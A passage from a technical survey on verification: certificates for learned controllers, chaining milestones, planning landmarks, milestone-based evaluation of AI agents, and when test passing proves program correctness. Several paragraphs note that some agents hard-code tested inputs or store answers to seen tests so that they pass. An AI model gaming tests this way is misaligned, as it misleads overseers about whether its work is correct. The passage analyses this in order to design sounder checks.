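The method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three dimensions. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers together with certificates for four systems. The hardest, a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to switch from hovering to forward flight, took 23 hours to certify 95%. The controllers succeeded every time in simulation, so the proved figure may be well below the real one.

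In ten dimensions, the last layer of the certificate was fitted to a million random samples rather than checked at every state, which took about a minute and a half. With very high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold on all but at most about one part in 8,000 of the sampled distribution. This doesn't guarantee that the system reaches the target, because even a small region where the conditions fail can lie on every route there, and the system can get stuck in it. The success probability follows only if the conditions also hold in the remaining part.

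Language models can write certificates as formulas instead of networks. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function and, where needed, a controller. For each condition, either an automatic solver checks it or an agent tries to prove it in Lean. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which may propose up to five candidates. In October 2026 the system certified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, 63 of them without feedback. The benchmark covers settling and avoiding in systems without random disturbances, and 25 of its problems have five or more dimensions.

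In one problem, the model proposed a controller and the barrier function 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂² to keep a two-dimensional system inside a circle. The automatic solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, which contains a cosine. The Lean agent proved that condition on its third attempt.

The same study shows how a relaxed check inflates success rates. Together, five earlier methods had certified 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle. Some accepted a numerical tolerance or left out a small neighbourhood of the goal, which the system must cross to reach it. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed when checked against the exact conditions, and the check was inconclusive for four of the other eight. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51 problems under the exact conditions.

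### When the system changes

Part of a guarantee can survive a change in the dynamics. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, assume that something unknown has happened in a known part of the state space, such as a water spill in one room of a warehouse. Let *c* be the lowest value that the reach-avoid certificate takes in that part. By the averaging argument above, at most 1/*c* of runs ever reach a value of *c*, so at most that share can enter the changed part. Counting all of those as failures leaves a guarantee of

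1 − 1/*c*, or the original probability if that is lower.

If *c* is 4, for instance, the system still succeeds at least 75% of the time, whatever effect the spill has. If *c* is below 1, the certificate guarantees nothing. No formula can give a stronger guarantee without more information about the change, because the system might freeze as soon as it touches the affected part.

In one example, a robot had a certified 88% chance of getting from one room to the next, and an obstacle in a third room lowered this to 70%. Across 63 such cases, training a new certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes on average and usually gave a lower guarantee than reusing the old one, which took about a thousandth of the computation. But the method requires knowing where the change is. A stronger wind that blows everywhere, as in the linear example, also affects the starting states, so the method can reclaim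 nothing.

Another option is to check the certificate while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested this on a six-dimensional simulation of one satellite approaching another. For one neural barrier function, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. Their monitor calculates at every step which states the satellite could reach in the next few seconds, and checks the conditions only there. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. The monitor found faults in the unfinished certificate on 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and on 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

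A warning helps only if there is a fail-safe that can still work, and there may be too little time for that if a satellite is already close to the edge of the safe region. The monitor also uses the model to predict the reachable states, so its predictions can be wrong if the model is wrong.

Yu and colleagues don't use a model of the system's dynamics. They run the system, record the states where it violates the safety property or the certificate violates one of its conditions, and retrain both networks on those states. They monitor the certificate as well as the system because some faults can't be detected from the system's behavior alone. No finite run shows that a system will never settle, because it might settle later, but a single step on which the certificate fails to fall as required shows that the proof doesn't apply. In the example with the steady push of 0.3, one step that starts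 and ends at 1.5 would be enough to show this. Retraining stops when the monitor finds no more violations. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, this can't guarantee correctness when the dynamics are unknown, because nobody has checked the states that the runs never visited.

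## Choosing milestones that together guarantee the goal

A proof for one program or a certificate for one controller covers a single stage of a long task. People often judge the whole task by milestones, which are checkable conditions at the end of each stage. Passing every milestone guarantees the goal only if the stages fit together, which depends on two sets of states for each stage. A stage is known to work from its *entry states*, and its *exit states* are those that pass its milestone.

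### Five conditions

A chain of milestones guarantees the goal if:

1. The task starts in an entry state of the first stage.
2. Every exit state of a stage is an entry state of the next stage.
3. Every exit state of the last stage meets the goal.
4. Every stage ends in one of its exit states, whichever entry state it starts from.
5. No later stage undoes an earlier result that the task still needs.

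Conditions 1 and 4 guarantee that the first stage ends in one of its exit states. This state is also an entry state of the second stage, by condition 2, so the second stage ends in one of its own exit states. The same argument applies to each later stage, including the last, whose exit states all meet the goal by condition 3.

Condition 5 doesn't appear in this argument. Conditions 2 and 3 would already cover it if every milestone described everything that the later stages and the goal need. But milestones are rarely that complete. People check each result once and rely on condition 5, the assumption that the result stays true.

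Suppose an agent has to move a photo collection from an old drive to a new one and leave the old drive empty. The first stage copies the photos, and its milestone is that the new drive holds an identical copy of each one. The second stage erases the old drive, and its milestone is that the old drive is empty. An agent that erased both drives would pass the second milestone, so the two milestones guarantee the goal only if the copies survive the second stage. They normally do, but if a program keeps the two drives synchronized, erasing the old drive erases the copies too. The photos are then lost even though each milestone was true when the checker tested it.

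The other conditions can also fail. If the new drive is too small, the task doesn't start in an entry state of the copying stage. If the connection drops, the copying may hang forever. In both cases the originals are still there, and someone will probably notice the failure. A weak first milestone is more dangerous. If the checker only counts files, a half-copied photo passes, and the second stage then erases the only good version.

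The simplest way to guard against a later stage undoing an earlier result is to check the result again at the end. If the final check covers the whole goal, the guarantee no longer depends on the earlier milestones. Intermediate milestones matter most to the guarantee when a later stage destroys evidence that the final check would need. For example, once the agent has erased the old drive, nobody can compare the copied photos with the originals. Either the comparison has to happen before the erasing starts, or the first stage has to save a fingerprint of each photo (a short code computed from its contents) for the final check to use.

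### The rule for sequences of statements

Hoare's rule for joining two pieces of program text has the same form. Write {P} S {Q} for the claim that if P is true when S starts, and S stops, then Q is true afterwards. The rule is that

{P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R} together give {P} S; T {R},

where S; T means S followed by T. The middle condition Q is the milestone. Another of Hoare's rules allows S to establish more than T requires, which corresponds to exit states that lie inside a larger set of entry states.

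In the division program, S is the pair of assignments that set *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*, and T is the loop. The milestone between them is the loop invariant, *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. The assignments make the invariant true, and if it is true when the loop starts, the postcondition is true when the loop ends.

The proof that the loop stops also depends on *b* > 0. The precondition includes this, and neither assignment changes *b*, so it is still true when the loop begins. For total correctness, the milestone must therefore include *b* > 0, even though no statement in the program establishes it.

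Hoare's rule gives only partial correctness, so condition 4 needs a separate proof for each stage. Condition 5 is part of the rule, because R describes the final state and the proof of T has to show that T preserves whatever R needs. This assumes that nothing else changes the state. If several programs or agents work on the same files at once, the proof must also show that no step by one falsifies a condition that another relies on.

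### Bringing a thrown ball to rest

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, applied the idea to a robot arm with a flat paddle. Someone throws a ping-pong ball into the robot's workspace, and the robot has to bring it to rest on the paddle at a chosen place. A thin beam divides the workspace. The paddle can pass under the beam and the ball can pass over it, but the two can't touch there, so the robot has to knock the ball across.

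No single controller could do all of this. Each one has a *domain*, the set of states from which it brings the ball to its own goal. One controller *prepares* another if its goal lies inside the other's domain, which is condition 2 again. Three kinds of controller finish the task. Juggling hits the ball repeatedly towards a fixed point, catching takes the energy out of the bounces, and palming holds the ball steady on the paddle. Juggling prepares catching, and catching prepares palming. Juggling doesn't prepare palming, because a juggled ball is still bouncing too high, so a chain without catching would fail even though both of its controllers work.

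The researchers built the chain backwards. They began with palming at the chosen place, added a controller that prepares it, then one that prepares that controller, and so on until the domains covered the region where the ball arrives. At each moment the robot runs the controller nearest the end of the chain whose domain contains the ball's current state, rather than following the chain in a fixed order. If something knocks the ball back to an earlier stage, an earlier controller takes over, so the guarantee holds after any disturbance that leaves the ball within one of the domains. The researchers also limited each domain to states from which its controller never drives the ball into an obstacle, so the combined controller never does either.

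In theory this design always succeeds, but in 60 trials with carefully introduced balls, it succeeded 49 times. In five of the failures, the robot knocked the ball out of every domain while sending it over the beam. In the other six, it lost the ball between catching and palming. The proof assumed exact domains and accurate tracking of the ball. But the domains were estimated from simulations and experiments, and the vision system sometimes misjudged the ball's position, so condition 2, which held in the model, did not always hold for the real ball.

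For another 60 trials, Burridge and colleagues added backup controllers with larger domains that they had not proved safe, and they made the domain for catching smaller. Of these trials, 57 succeeded. With the smaller catching domain, the robot failed far more catches, but it recovered from 52 of them and lost the ball after only 3, compared with 6 recoveries and 6 losses before. Because both changes were made together, the trials don't show how much each one helped.

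In a third set of 60 trials, the throws were wild and the robot succeeded only 23 times. All 23 successes came from the 25 good throws that landed near the paddle. The robot often couldn't reach the others in time, so those trials did not meet condition 1.

### How success rates multiply

Condition 4 requires every stage to succeed every time, which most learned controllers can't do. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) instead requires each stage to succeed with a minimum probability. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, to train separate controllers that each cross one room of a labyrinth. Each controller must get from an entry state to an exit state within a time limit, with at least a specified probability.

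Suppose each stage succeeds with probability at least *p* from every one of its entry states. The first stage then succeeds with probability at least *p*. When it does, it leaves the system in an entry state of the second stage, which succeeds with probability at least *p* whichever entry state that is. So both succeed with probability at least *p* × *p*, and *n* stages in a row succeed with probability at least

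*p*^*n*.

If the stages have different minimum probabilities, their product replaces *p*^*n*. The failures don't have to be independent, because *p* already allows for the worst state the earlier stages could leave. But the description of the state has to include everything that affects later success, such as the battery charge left after the first stage.

The bound falls quickly as the chain grows. With *p* = 0.98, ten stages succeed with probability at least 0.817, and fifty stages with at least 0.364. To guarantee 95% overall, *p* must be about 0.9949 for ten stages and about 0.9990 for fifty.

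Neary and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a high-level plan chooses the next controller after each success. They also use it in reverse, with an algorithm that calculates the success rate each controller needs for the system to cross the labyrinth with probability 0.95. The shortest route went through rooms containing lava, and touching the lava ends the run. One lava room needed a controller with a success rate of about 0.97, but training stalled at 0.88. The algorithm then chose a longer route through five safer rooms, set a target of about 0.99 for each, and met the overall requirement.

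In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with controllers that saw only images of their immediate surroundings. The lava room's controller reached a success rate of 0.94 this time, but that was still too low for the whole route, which had a predicted rate of 0.91, so the algorithm changed the route again.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

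The bound uses a stage's lowest success rate over all its entry states, because the average can be high even when the stage always fails from one of them, and the previous stage may end in that state.

Suppose a robot's second stage can begin anywhere in a doorway one metre wide. That stage's controller always fails within two centimetres of the left edge and always works elsewhere, so a test with evenly spread starting positions gives a success rate of 98%. But if the first stage's controller always follows the left wall, the robot enters the doorway in those two centimetres every time, and the whole chain never succeeds.

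If testers measure each stage's average success rate from the states in which the earlier stages leave the system, the product of those rates is the chain's actual success rate. That product applies only to the chain they tested. If someone retrains the first controller, the robot may enter the doorway at a different place, and the old measurement of the second stage no longer applies. If each stage's rate holds from every entry state, an engineer can replace one stage without retesting the others.

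The lowest success rate is hard to measure because a stage may have infinitely many entry states. In the labyrinth experiments, the researchers ran each controller 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the share of runs that succeeded, which they acknowledge is only a rough estimate of the lowest rate. Their predictions closely matched how often the full system succeeded, so the estimates were good enough for planning, but they don't establish the theorem's guarantee.

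A chain of stages is less fragile when each stage accepts a wider range of starting states than the previous stage can end in. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), a wheeled robot finishes a stage when it is within 1 metre of a target position and about 23 degrees of a target direction. The next stage accepts any start within 3 metres and about 29 degrees of those targets, so it can tolerate a further position error of up to 2 metres at the handover.

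In the same experiment, one milestone was too strict for the real world. One route succeeded in five simulated runs in a row, but the real robot never ended one of the stages facing the required direction, probably because the simulation was inaccurate about turning on loose gravel. The team relaxed the directions required at both ends of that stage. This also changed the end of the previous stage and the start of the next, so they retrained all three controllers.

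### Milestones that every solution must pass

In automated planning, the study of how programs find sequences of actions, a *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every solution. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) notes that the facts in the goal are trivially landmarks. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls a set of facts a disjunctive landmark if every solution must make at least one of them true. For example, if a traveller must cross a river by bridge or ferry, "on the bridge or on the ferry" is a landmark, though neither fact alone is.

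A run that misses a landmark has failed, but reaching every landmark is not sufficient for success. Suppose three blocks lie on a table, and the task is to stack A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. An agent puts A on B, moves A back to the table, puts B on C and stops. Both "A on B" and "B on C" have been true at some point, so a checklist that ticks each item once would be complete even though the tower is unfinished. To be sufficient, the check has to find both facts true at the end.

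Planning programs order landmarks to avoid this kind of undoing. Under the definition in *The LAMA Planner* (2014), aiming for "B on C" first is "reasonable" because a planner that began with "A on B" would have to take A off again to move B. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* notes that solutions don't have to follow reasonable orders, and that for some tasks no solution does. A checker that required a reasonable order would therefore produce false fails.

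Passing every milestone in a guaranteed chain shows that the task is done, but missing one may only mean that the agent took another route. Landmarks are better for stopping a hopeless run early, because every route to the goal passes through them.

### How milestone scores underestimated agents

This difference caused an error in Google DeepMind's milestone method, an early way of evaluating AI agents. Evaluators wanted to know how often an agent could complete tasks at which it rarely succeeded, including dangerous ones. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand runs, evaluators need a thousand runs on average to see one success. They therefore divided the task into steps, started the agent at each step as if the earlier ones were done, measured how often it completed that step, and multiplied the rates.

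*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) compared these estimates with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. The tasks came mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and the agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers first counted a run as a success only if the agent gave the correct value for every milestone in order. On nine of the ten tasks, the true success rate was within the method's margin of error. When they instead counted every run with a correct final answer, the true rate was outside the margin on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

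The method measured success along one route, but the agents could also reach the right answer in other ways. If an agent completes the planned route in 30% of runs and finds another solution in a further 20%, the milestones give an estimate of 30%, but the true rate is 50%. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, which should favour the method. They expected larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several problems.

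Underestimating an agent's success rate does no harm if the user wants assurance that the agent will finish a job, because the true rate is at least as high. But it is a serious flaw in a test for dangerous abilities, where the evaluator needs to know that the true rate is no higher than the estimate.

The starting states can cause an error in the other direction. DeepMind's evaluators started each step from a human-written solution, whereas Højmark and colleagues used states from the agent's own successful attempts. If the human solution leaves tidier files or clearer notes than the agent would, the agent's measured success rate on the next step will be higher than its rate in a real run, as it was for the robot tested at evenly spread positions in the doorway.

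### Writing a check for each segment

The benchmark in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, November 2026) builds more of the composition conditions into its checks. It has 105 tasks, which an agent carries out using a computer's command line. Each task has three to six segments, and the agent receives the next segment only after it declares the current one finished. It passes the task only if it passes every segment.

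Another AI agent wrote the tasks. For each segment, it first did the work in real software and then wrote a reference solution and the checks. It had to write checks that fail in two situations:

- The segment's work has not started.
- The work is finished except for its *key step*, a step at which the usual method goes wrong in that particular environment.

In one task, a plugin has to work with the installed version of a networking program called pppd. Copying the plugin into the right directory produces no error, so a check that only looked for the file would pass even if the plugin didn't work. The benchmark's check also has pppd load the plugin from that directory and looks for the message confirming that it loaded.

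The last segment changes the whole system, for example by moving an installation to another directory. Its checks retest the results of all earlier segments, so an agent that breaks any of them during the change fails.

To test the checks, Huang and colleagues replayed the reference solutions with parts removed. The checks failed in 601 of 602 segments when run before the work began, and in 598 of 604 when the key step was missing. When the researchers removed a key step and then ran the reference solution for the next segment, that segment's checks failed in 421 of 500 cases. In the other 79, the checks passed without the result that the segment was supposed to depend on. These replays test only two kinds of unfinished work, so the checks may still accept other kinds. The milestones are much better than a list of expected files, but nobody has shown that meeting them all guarantees the goal.

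The results also show how success rates multiply across segments. Among the runs that reached a given segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. As a result, 47% and 16% of their runs, respectively, passed all six segments. The product of the segment pass rates matches the real success rate here because the researchers measured each segment starting from the states that the agent's own earlier work had produced.

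## Deciding when passing tests proves correctness

Most checks on an agent's code are tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. A single failure proves that the program is wrong, but passing proves that it is right only if a program that is correct on the tested inputs must also be correct on all the others.

### Reliable and valid rules for choosing tests

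Goodenough and Gerhart looked for this link in the rule that a tester follows when choosing inputs, such as "at least one negative number and one positive number". In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), they proved that a program is correct if it passes a test set chosen by a rule that is both reliable and valid. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, gives the definitions in logical notation. In words, a rule is, for a given program:

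- *reliable* if the program passes every test set that the rule allows, or fails every one;
- *valid* if, whenever the program gives a wrong answer for some input, it fails at least one test set that the rule allows.

To prove the theorem, suppose a program passes one of these test sets but is wrong for some input. Because the rule is valid, the program must fail some test set that the rule allows. Because the rule is reliable, it must then fail every test set the rule allows, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

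Suppose a program should return *x*² for any whole number from 0 upwards, but the programmer has written *x* + *x*. The program is right for 0 and 2 and wrong for everything else. Here are three rules for choosing a single input:

| Rule | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | yes, the program always passes | no |
| any number | no, it passes on 2 and fails on 3 | yes |
| any number above 2 | yes, it always fails | yes |

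### Why the theorem is hard to use

The rule "any number above 2" works for this mistake but not for others. If the program were wrong only for 7, the rule would be unreliable, because a tester who chose 8 would see a pass. So a tester must already know something about the possible errors to choose a reliable and valid rule.

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, found that, for any one program, every rule is reliable, valid or both. If a rule isn't valid, the program has an error but passes every test set the rule allows, so its results are consistent and the rule is reliable. If the program is correct, every rule is both reliable and valid, even one that requires no tests. So once a program has passed a test set chosen by some rule, the rule is both reliable and valid exactly when the program is correct. Proving that the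 rule is both is no easier than proving the program correct in some other way.

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the inputs into groups so that the program handles either all of a group correctly or none of it. One test from each group is then enough to show that the program is correct. Testers do this informally when they try one negative number, zero and one positive number, but they only assume that the program's inputs divide this way.

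Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no procedure can produce, for every program, a set of tests that is certain to expose an error if there is one. This is true even though such a set always exists. For a wrong program, one input that it gets wrong is enough, and for a correct program the empty set is enough.

No procedure can always find a finite set of tests that settles whether a program is correct, because such a procedure could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs some computation for *n* steps, and returns 1 if the computation has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification is "always return 0", the program is correct only if the computation never finishes. Running a set of tests that settles the program's correctness would therefore reveal whether the computation ever finishes, and Turing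 proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every computation.

### Stating what the tests assume

Testers can still prove correctness for programs about which they know something. Bernot, in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, treats a test set as one part of a package. The other parts are a set of hypotheses about the program and an *oracle*, which is whatever decides if an output is right. The package should satisfy

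hypotheses + success of the tests according to the oracle ⇔ correctness.

The left-to-right direction means that if the hypotheses are true, only correct programs pass. The right-to-left direction means that every correct program satisfies the hypotheses and passes.

The hypotheses limit which programs the agent could have written, just as R, the set of outcomes it can reach, did in the condition C ∩ R ⊆ G. Every wrong program that the hypotheses allow must fail at least one test. The hypothesis "the program is correct" requires no tests, while very weak hypotheses may require infinitely many. If the hypotheses allow only finitely many programs, a finite number of tests is enough, because each wrong program differs from the right one on at least one input. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) also proves that the expected number of tests is at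 most the logarithm of the number of programs.

Bernot applies this to a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. One hypothesis is that if the function works on all lists up to a certain length, it works on longer ones. This would be false if an error appeared only in lists of more than a thousand numbers. Another hypothesis is that only the relative order of the numbers matters, which would be false if an error appeared only when inserting 7. Under this second hypothesis, the tester checks insertion into a list of three with 24 tests, one for each relative order of the four numbers. Bernot concedes that such hypotheses may look unreasonable, but argues that testers already rely on them without saying so.

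The oracle may need hypotheses of its own. In another of Bernot's examples, a program manages a stack, a pile in which one can add, read or remove only the top item. To check whether two stacks are equal, the oracle compares their heights, then reads and removes their items one by one. A bug makes the program return the stack's height instead of the top item only when it has added exactly one item since the last removal. The oracle never adds items during the comparison, so it can report two stacks as equal even though, if the same item were added to both, reading the top item would then give different results.

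*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) observes that oracles in practice rarely catch every wrong result even on the inputs tested, for instance because they check only some of the outputs. An oracle can also be too strict. One that requires exactly 1⅓ will reject 1.3334, which may be accurate enough for the application.

### Testing every input

If a program has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A function of one byte has 256 inputs, but a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion a second.

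Even passing a test on every possible input proves a program correct only if its output depends on nothing but the input. A program that also reads the clock or remembers earlier calls can give the right answer during the test and a wrong one later.

### Testing a program that remembers

Tests can still prove correctness for a program with memory if there is a known limit on how much it can remember. A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next input determine its response and next state. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes what is now called the W-method for testing such machines.

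Take a turnstile that starts locked. A coin unlocks it, further coins have no effect, and it locks again after one person has pushed through. It has two states, and pushing tells them apart, because the bar opens only when the turnstile is unlocked. The W-method produces tests that try each input in each state and then push to find out which state the turnstile is in:

| Test | Correct response to the pushes |
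|---|---|
| push, push | blocked, blocked |
| coin, coin, push | opens |
| coin, push, push | opens, blocked |

Any turnstile with at most two states that passes these three tests behaves correctly for every sequence of coins and pushes. A turnstile with three states can pass all three tests and still be incorrect. For example, one that counts up to two coins passes them, but it lets two people through after two coins.

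The W-method allows for more states by trying every sequence of a few extra inputs before the final push. Allowing for one extra state takes six tests, including "coin, coin, push, push", which exposes the turnstile that counts coins. Each further state doubles the number of tests, so 20 extra states require more than three million.

Chow worked out the tests by hand for three real designs, assuming each time that a correct design would have no more states than the one being checked:

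| System | States | Inputs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics commands | 7 | 18 | about 400 |
| Process control | 5 | 4 | 48 |
| Telephone switching | 11 | 5 | 135 |

The tests exposed eight errors in the graphics design and a subtle one in the process-control design. Chow had verified only a few of the telephone tests and found no errors.

These numbers are manageable, but the assumption about states may be false. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) points out that each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. For the telephone system, one such variable could add 11 states, and allowing for them would multiply the number of tests by roughly 5^11, or 49 million.

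Vaandrager and Melse therefore replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that a short sequence of inputs leads to each extra state from a state that the specification describes. They prove that suites from several established methods, including the W-method, still guarantee correctness under this assumption, though suites from three other methods don't always. For the turnstile, the six tests are enough if every state is within one input of either the starting state or the state after one coin. Such a turnstile can have up to five states, so the same tests are guaranteed to rule out many more faulty designs than under the original theorem.

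No finite set of tests can catch every faulty turnstile. A turnstile whose only fault is that it opens for free after a hundred pushes in a row will pass any set of tests that each have fewer than a hundred steps. In *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, Bonifacio and Moura (2015) calculate a number of states for any given test suite. If the machine being tested could have more states than that, passing the suite doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

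Testers can also save effort by proving only that a system meets its critical requirements. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a speed monitor that should apply the service brakes when a train goes too fast. Applying the emergency brakes instead would be uncomfortable but safe. Tests that guarantee only the critical requirements and allow harmless deviations like this one took 20% to 60% less effort than tests for full equivalence. A system that passes is guaranteed to meet those requirements, but a failure shows only that the system differs from its model somewhere, and the difference may be harmless.

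### Three tests for a quadratic

Whether passing tests proves a function correct depends on what we can assume about the function. For example, suppose an agent has to write a function that returns *x*², and the tests check it at 0, 1 and 2. If the function is a polynomial of degree at most two, passing proves that it is correct. Subtracting *x*² from it leaves another polynomial of degree at most two, which is zero at 0, 1 and 2. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most two has at most two zeros, so the difference must be zero everywhere, and the function is *x*².

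If the function can be something else, passing proves much less:

| Function | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| table of the tested answers, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Both wrong functions fail if we add a test at 3. But *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) passes all four tests and returns 40 at 4 instead of 16. Passing *d* + 1 tests proves correctness for polynomials of degree at most *d*, but for any finite set of tests, some wrong polynomial of higher degree passes, and so does a longer lookup table.

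The tester can make the hypothesis true by restricting what the agent submits. If the agent may supply only the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* in *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, it can't submit a cubic or a lookup table, and the three tests are enough.

Another option is to establish the hypothesis by analysing the code. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000) do this for simple recursive programs in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*. One of their examples is a program that reverses a list, and they want to prove that the result always has the same length as the original. They use the code to derive a function that gives the length of the result from the length of the input. The way this function calls itself places it in a family where any two functions that agree at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are identical. Passing the length test on four lists, one of each of these lengths, therefore proves that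 the program preserves the length of every list, though not that it reverses them.

### When the agent can break the hypothesis

For ordinary programs, testers often rely on a vaguer hypothesis, that the program is either correct or close to a correct one. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) calls this the competent programmer hypothesis and uses it to justify *mutation testing*. In mutation testing, the tester makes small changes to the program and checks that the tests can tell each changed version, or *mutant*, from the original. If the tests can distinguish the program from every nearby program that behaves differently, then a program that passes is either correct or, in the paper's word, "pathological".

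A stronger result has been proved for decision tables, which list the actions to take for different combinations of yes-or-no conditions. If no two rules in a table lead to the same set of actions, and a few other assumptions hold, tests that expose certain changes to single entries also expose every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. This takes at most about two tests per entry, so about 400 tests are enough for a table with ten rules and twenty conditions, which has about a million possible inputs.

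The competent programmer hypothesis is that human programmers try to write the right program and make only small mistakes. An agent that writes code to pass the tests may produce something far from any correct program, such as a lookup table. Some agents have written code that treats the tested inputs as special cases. Evidence that a test suite catches most human mistakes therefore doesn't show that it will catch an agent's.

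### Testing on random inputs

A tester who can't justify any hypothesis about the program can still limit how often it fails. The tester waits until the program is finished and then draws inputs at random from those it will meet in use. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of these inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ e^(−*pn*).

For *p* = 3/*n*, this is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the program passes all *n* tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/*n* of inputs. Passing 300 tests gives a bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million requires three million tests, and the tester needs a way to judge each output.

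The 95% confidence describes how reliably the procedure rejects a program that fails on 1% of inputs. Such a program has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. This doesn't mean that 95% of the programs that pass are good enough, because that share also depends on which programs are submitted. If every program submitted fails on 1% of inputs, so does every program that passes.

The program must be fixed before the tester draws the inputs. If the agent has seen the 300 inputs, it can write a program that stores their answers and fails on everything else. Drawing new inputs for each submission prevents this, but a faulty program can still pass by chance if the agent keeps submitting. If it submits 20 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes all 300 tests is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 600 tests per submission.

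The test inputs must also follow the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive in use. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, call such random testing "representative". Suppose a program handles every date correctly except 29 February, and the tester draws 300 dates uniformly at random from a four-year period. The program will probably pass, and it does fail on less than 1% of those dates. But if people use it to process the current date, it will fail for all of them on 29 February.

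Random inputs are much more effective at catching errors when the tester can also assume something about the program. For example, if the task is to compute *x*² and the tester assumes that the program computes a polynomial of degree at most three, a wrong program can agree with *x*² at no more than three points. If the tester draws one whole number at random from a million, the chance of missing the error is at most three in a million. This holds even if the agent knows in advance how the tester will choose the input, as long as it can't predict the number and can submit only polynomials of degree at most three.

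### Why code coverage gives no guarantee

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Zhu and colleagues define several versions. *Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement, *branch coverage* to take every branch, and *path coverage* to follow every route from the program's start to its end.

The program that returns *x* + *x* instead of *x*² has one statement and one path. A single test at *x* = 2 passes and gives full coverage of every kind. Running a statement once shows only what it does with the values it had at the time. Coverage also can't reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. If a calendar program has no code for leap years, tests can run every line without trying 29 February.

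Chow showed that testing every branch of a finite-state machine exposes any wrong response but can miss a move to the wrong state. For the turnstile, the sequence "push, coin, coin, push" tests both inputs in both states. A faulty turnstile that never locks again after the first coin gives the right response at every step of this sequence. The W-method catches the fault because the second push in "coin, push, push" checks whether the turnstile has locked again.

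Goodenough and Gerhart had already given examples in which testing every statement or path was not enough. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) found that, even for very restricted kinds of program, the common coverage measures come nowhere near guaranteeing correctness. Low coverage is still informative, because tests can't find an error in a line they never run.

Mutation testing is more demanding because it checks whether the tests fail when the program is changed. One mutant of the program that returns *x* + *x* returns *x* × *x* instead. Both return 4 when *x* is 2, so the test can't distinguish them, although they give different answers when *x* is 3. The tester learns that the test is too weak, and in this case the surviving mutant happens to be the correct program.

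## Checking that the specification says what was wanted

People and models make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, and no proof can rule out all of these mistakes. A proof relates one formal statement to another, and a person's intention isn't a formal statement until somebody writes it down. Proving the specification equivalent to a second one doesn't solve the problem, because the second one also has to match the intention.

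A single example that the specification accepts and the user rejects, or the reverse, proves the specification wrong, so people can test a specification much as they test a program.

### How a specification can be wrong

A precondition and a postcondition can each accept too much or too little. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns its first position, or −1 if the number isn't there:

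| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Any position of the number will do | A wrong program can pass |
| Postcondition rejects right outputs | The answer can't be −1 | A correct program fails |
| Precondition excludes real inputs | The list can't contain repeats | A program that goes wrong on repeats can pass |
| Precondition admits invalid inputs | The list can be unsorted | A correct program can fail |

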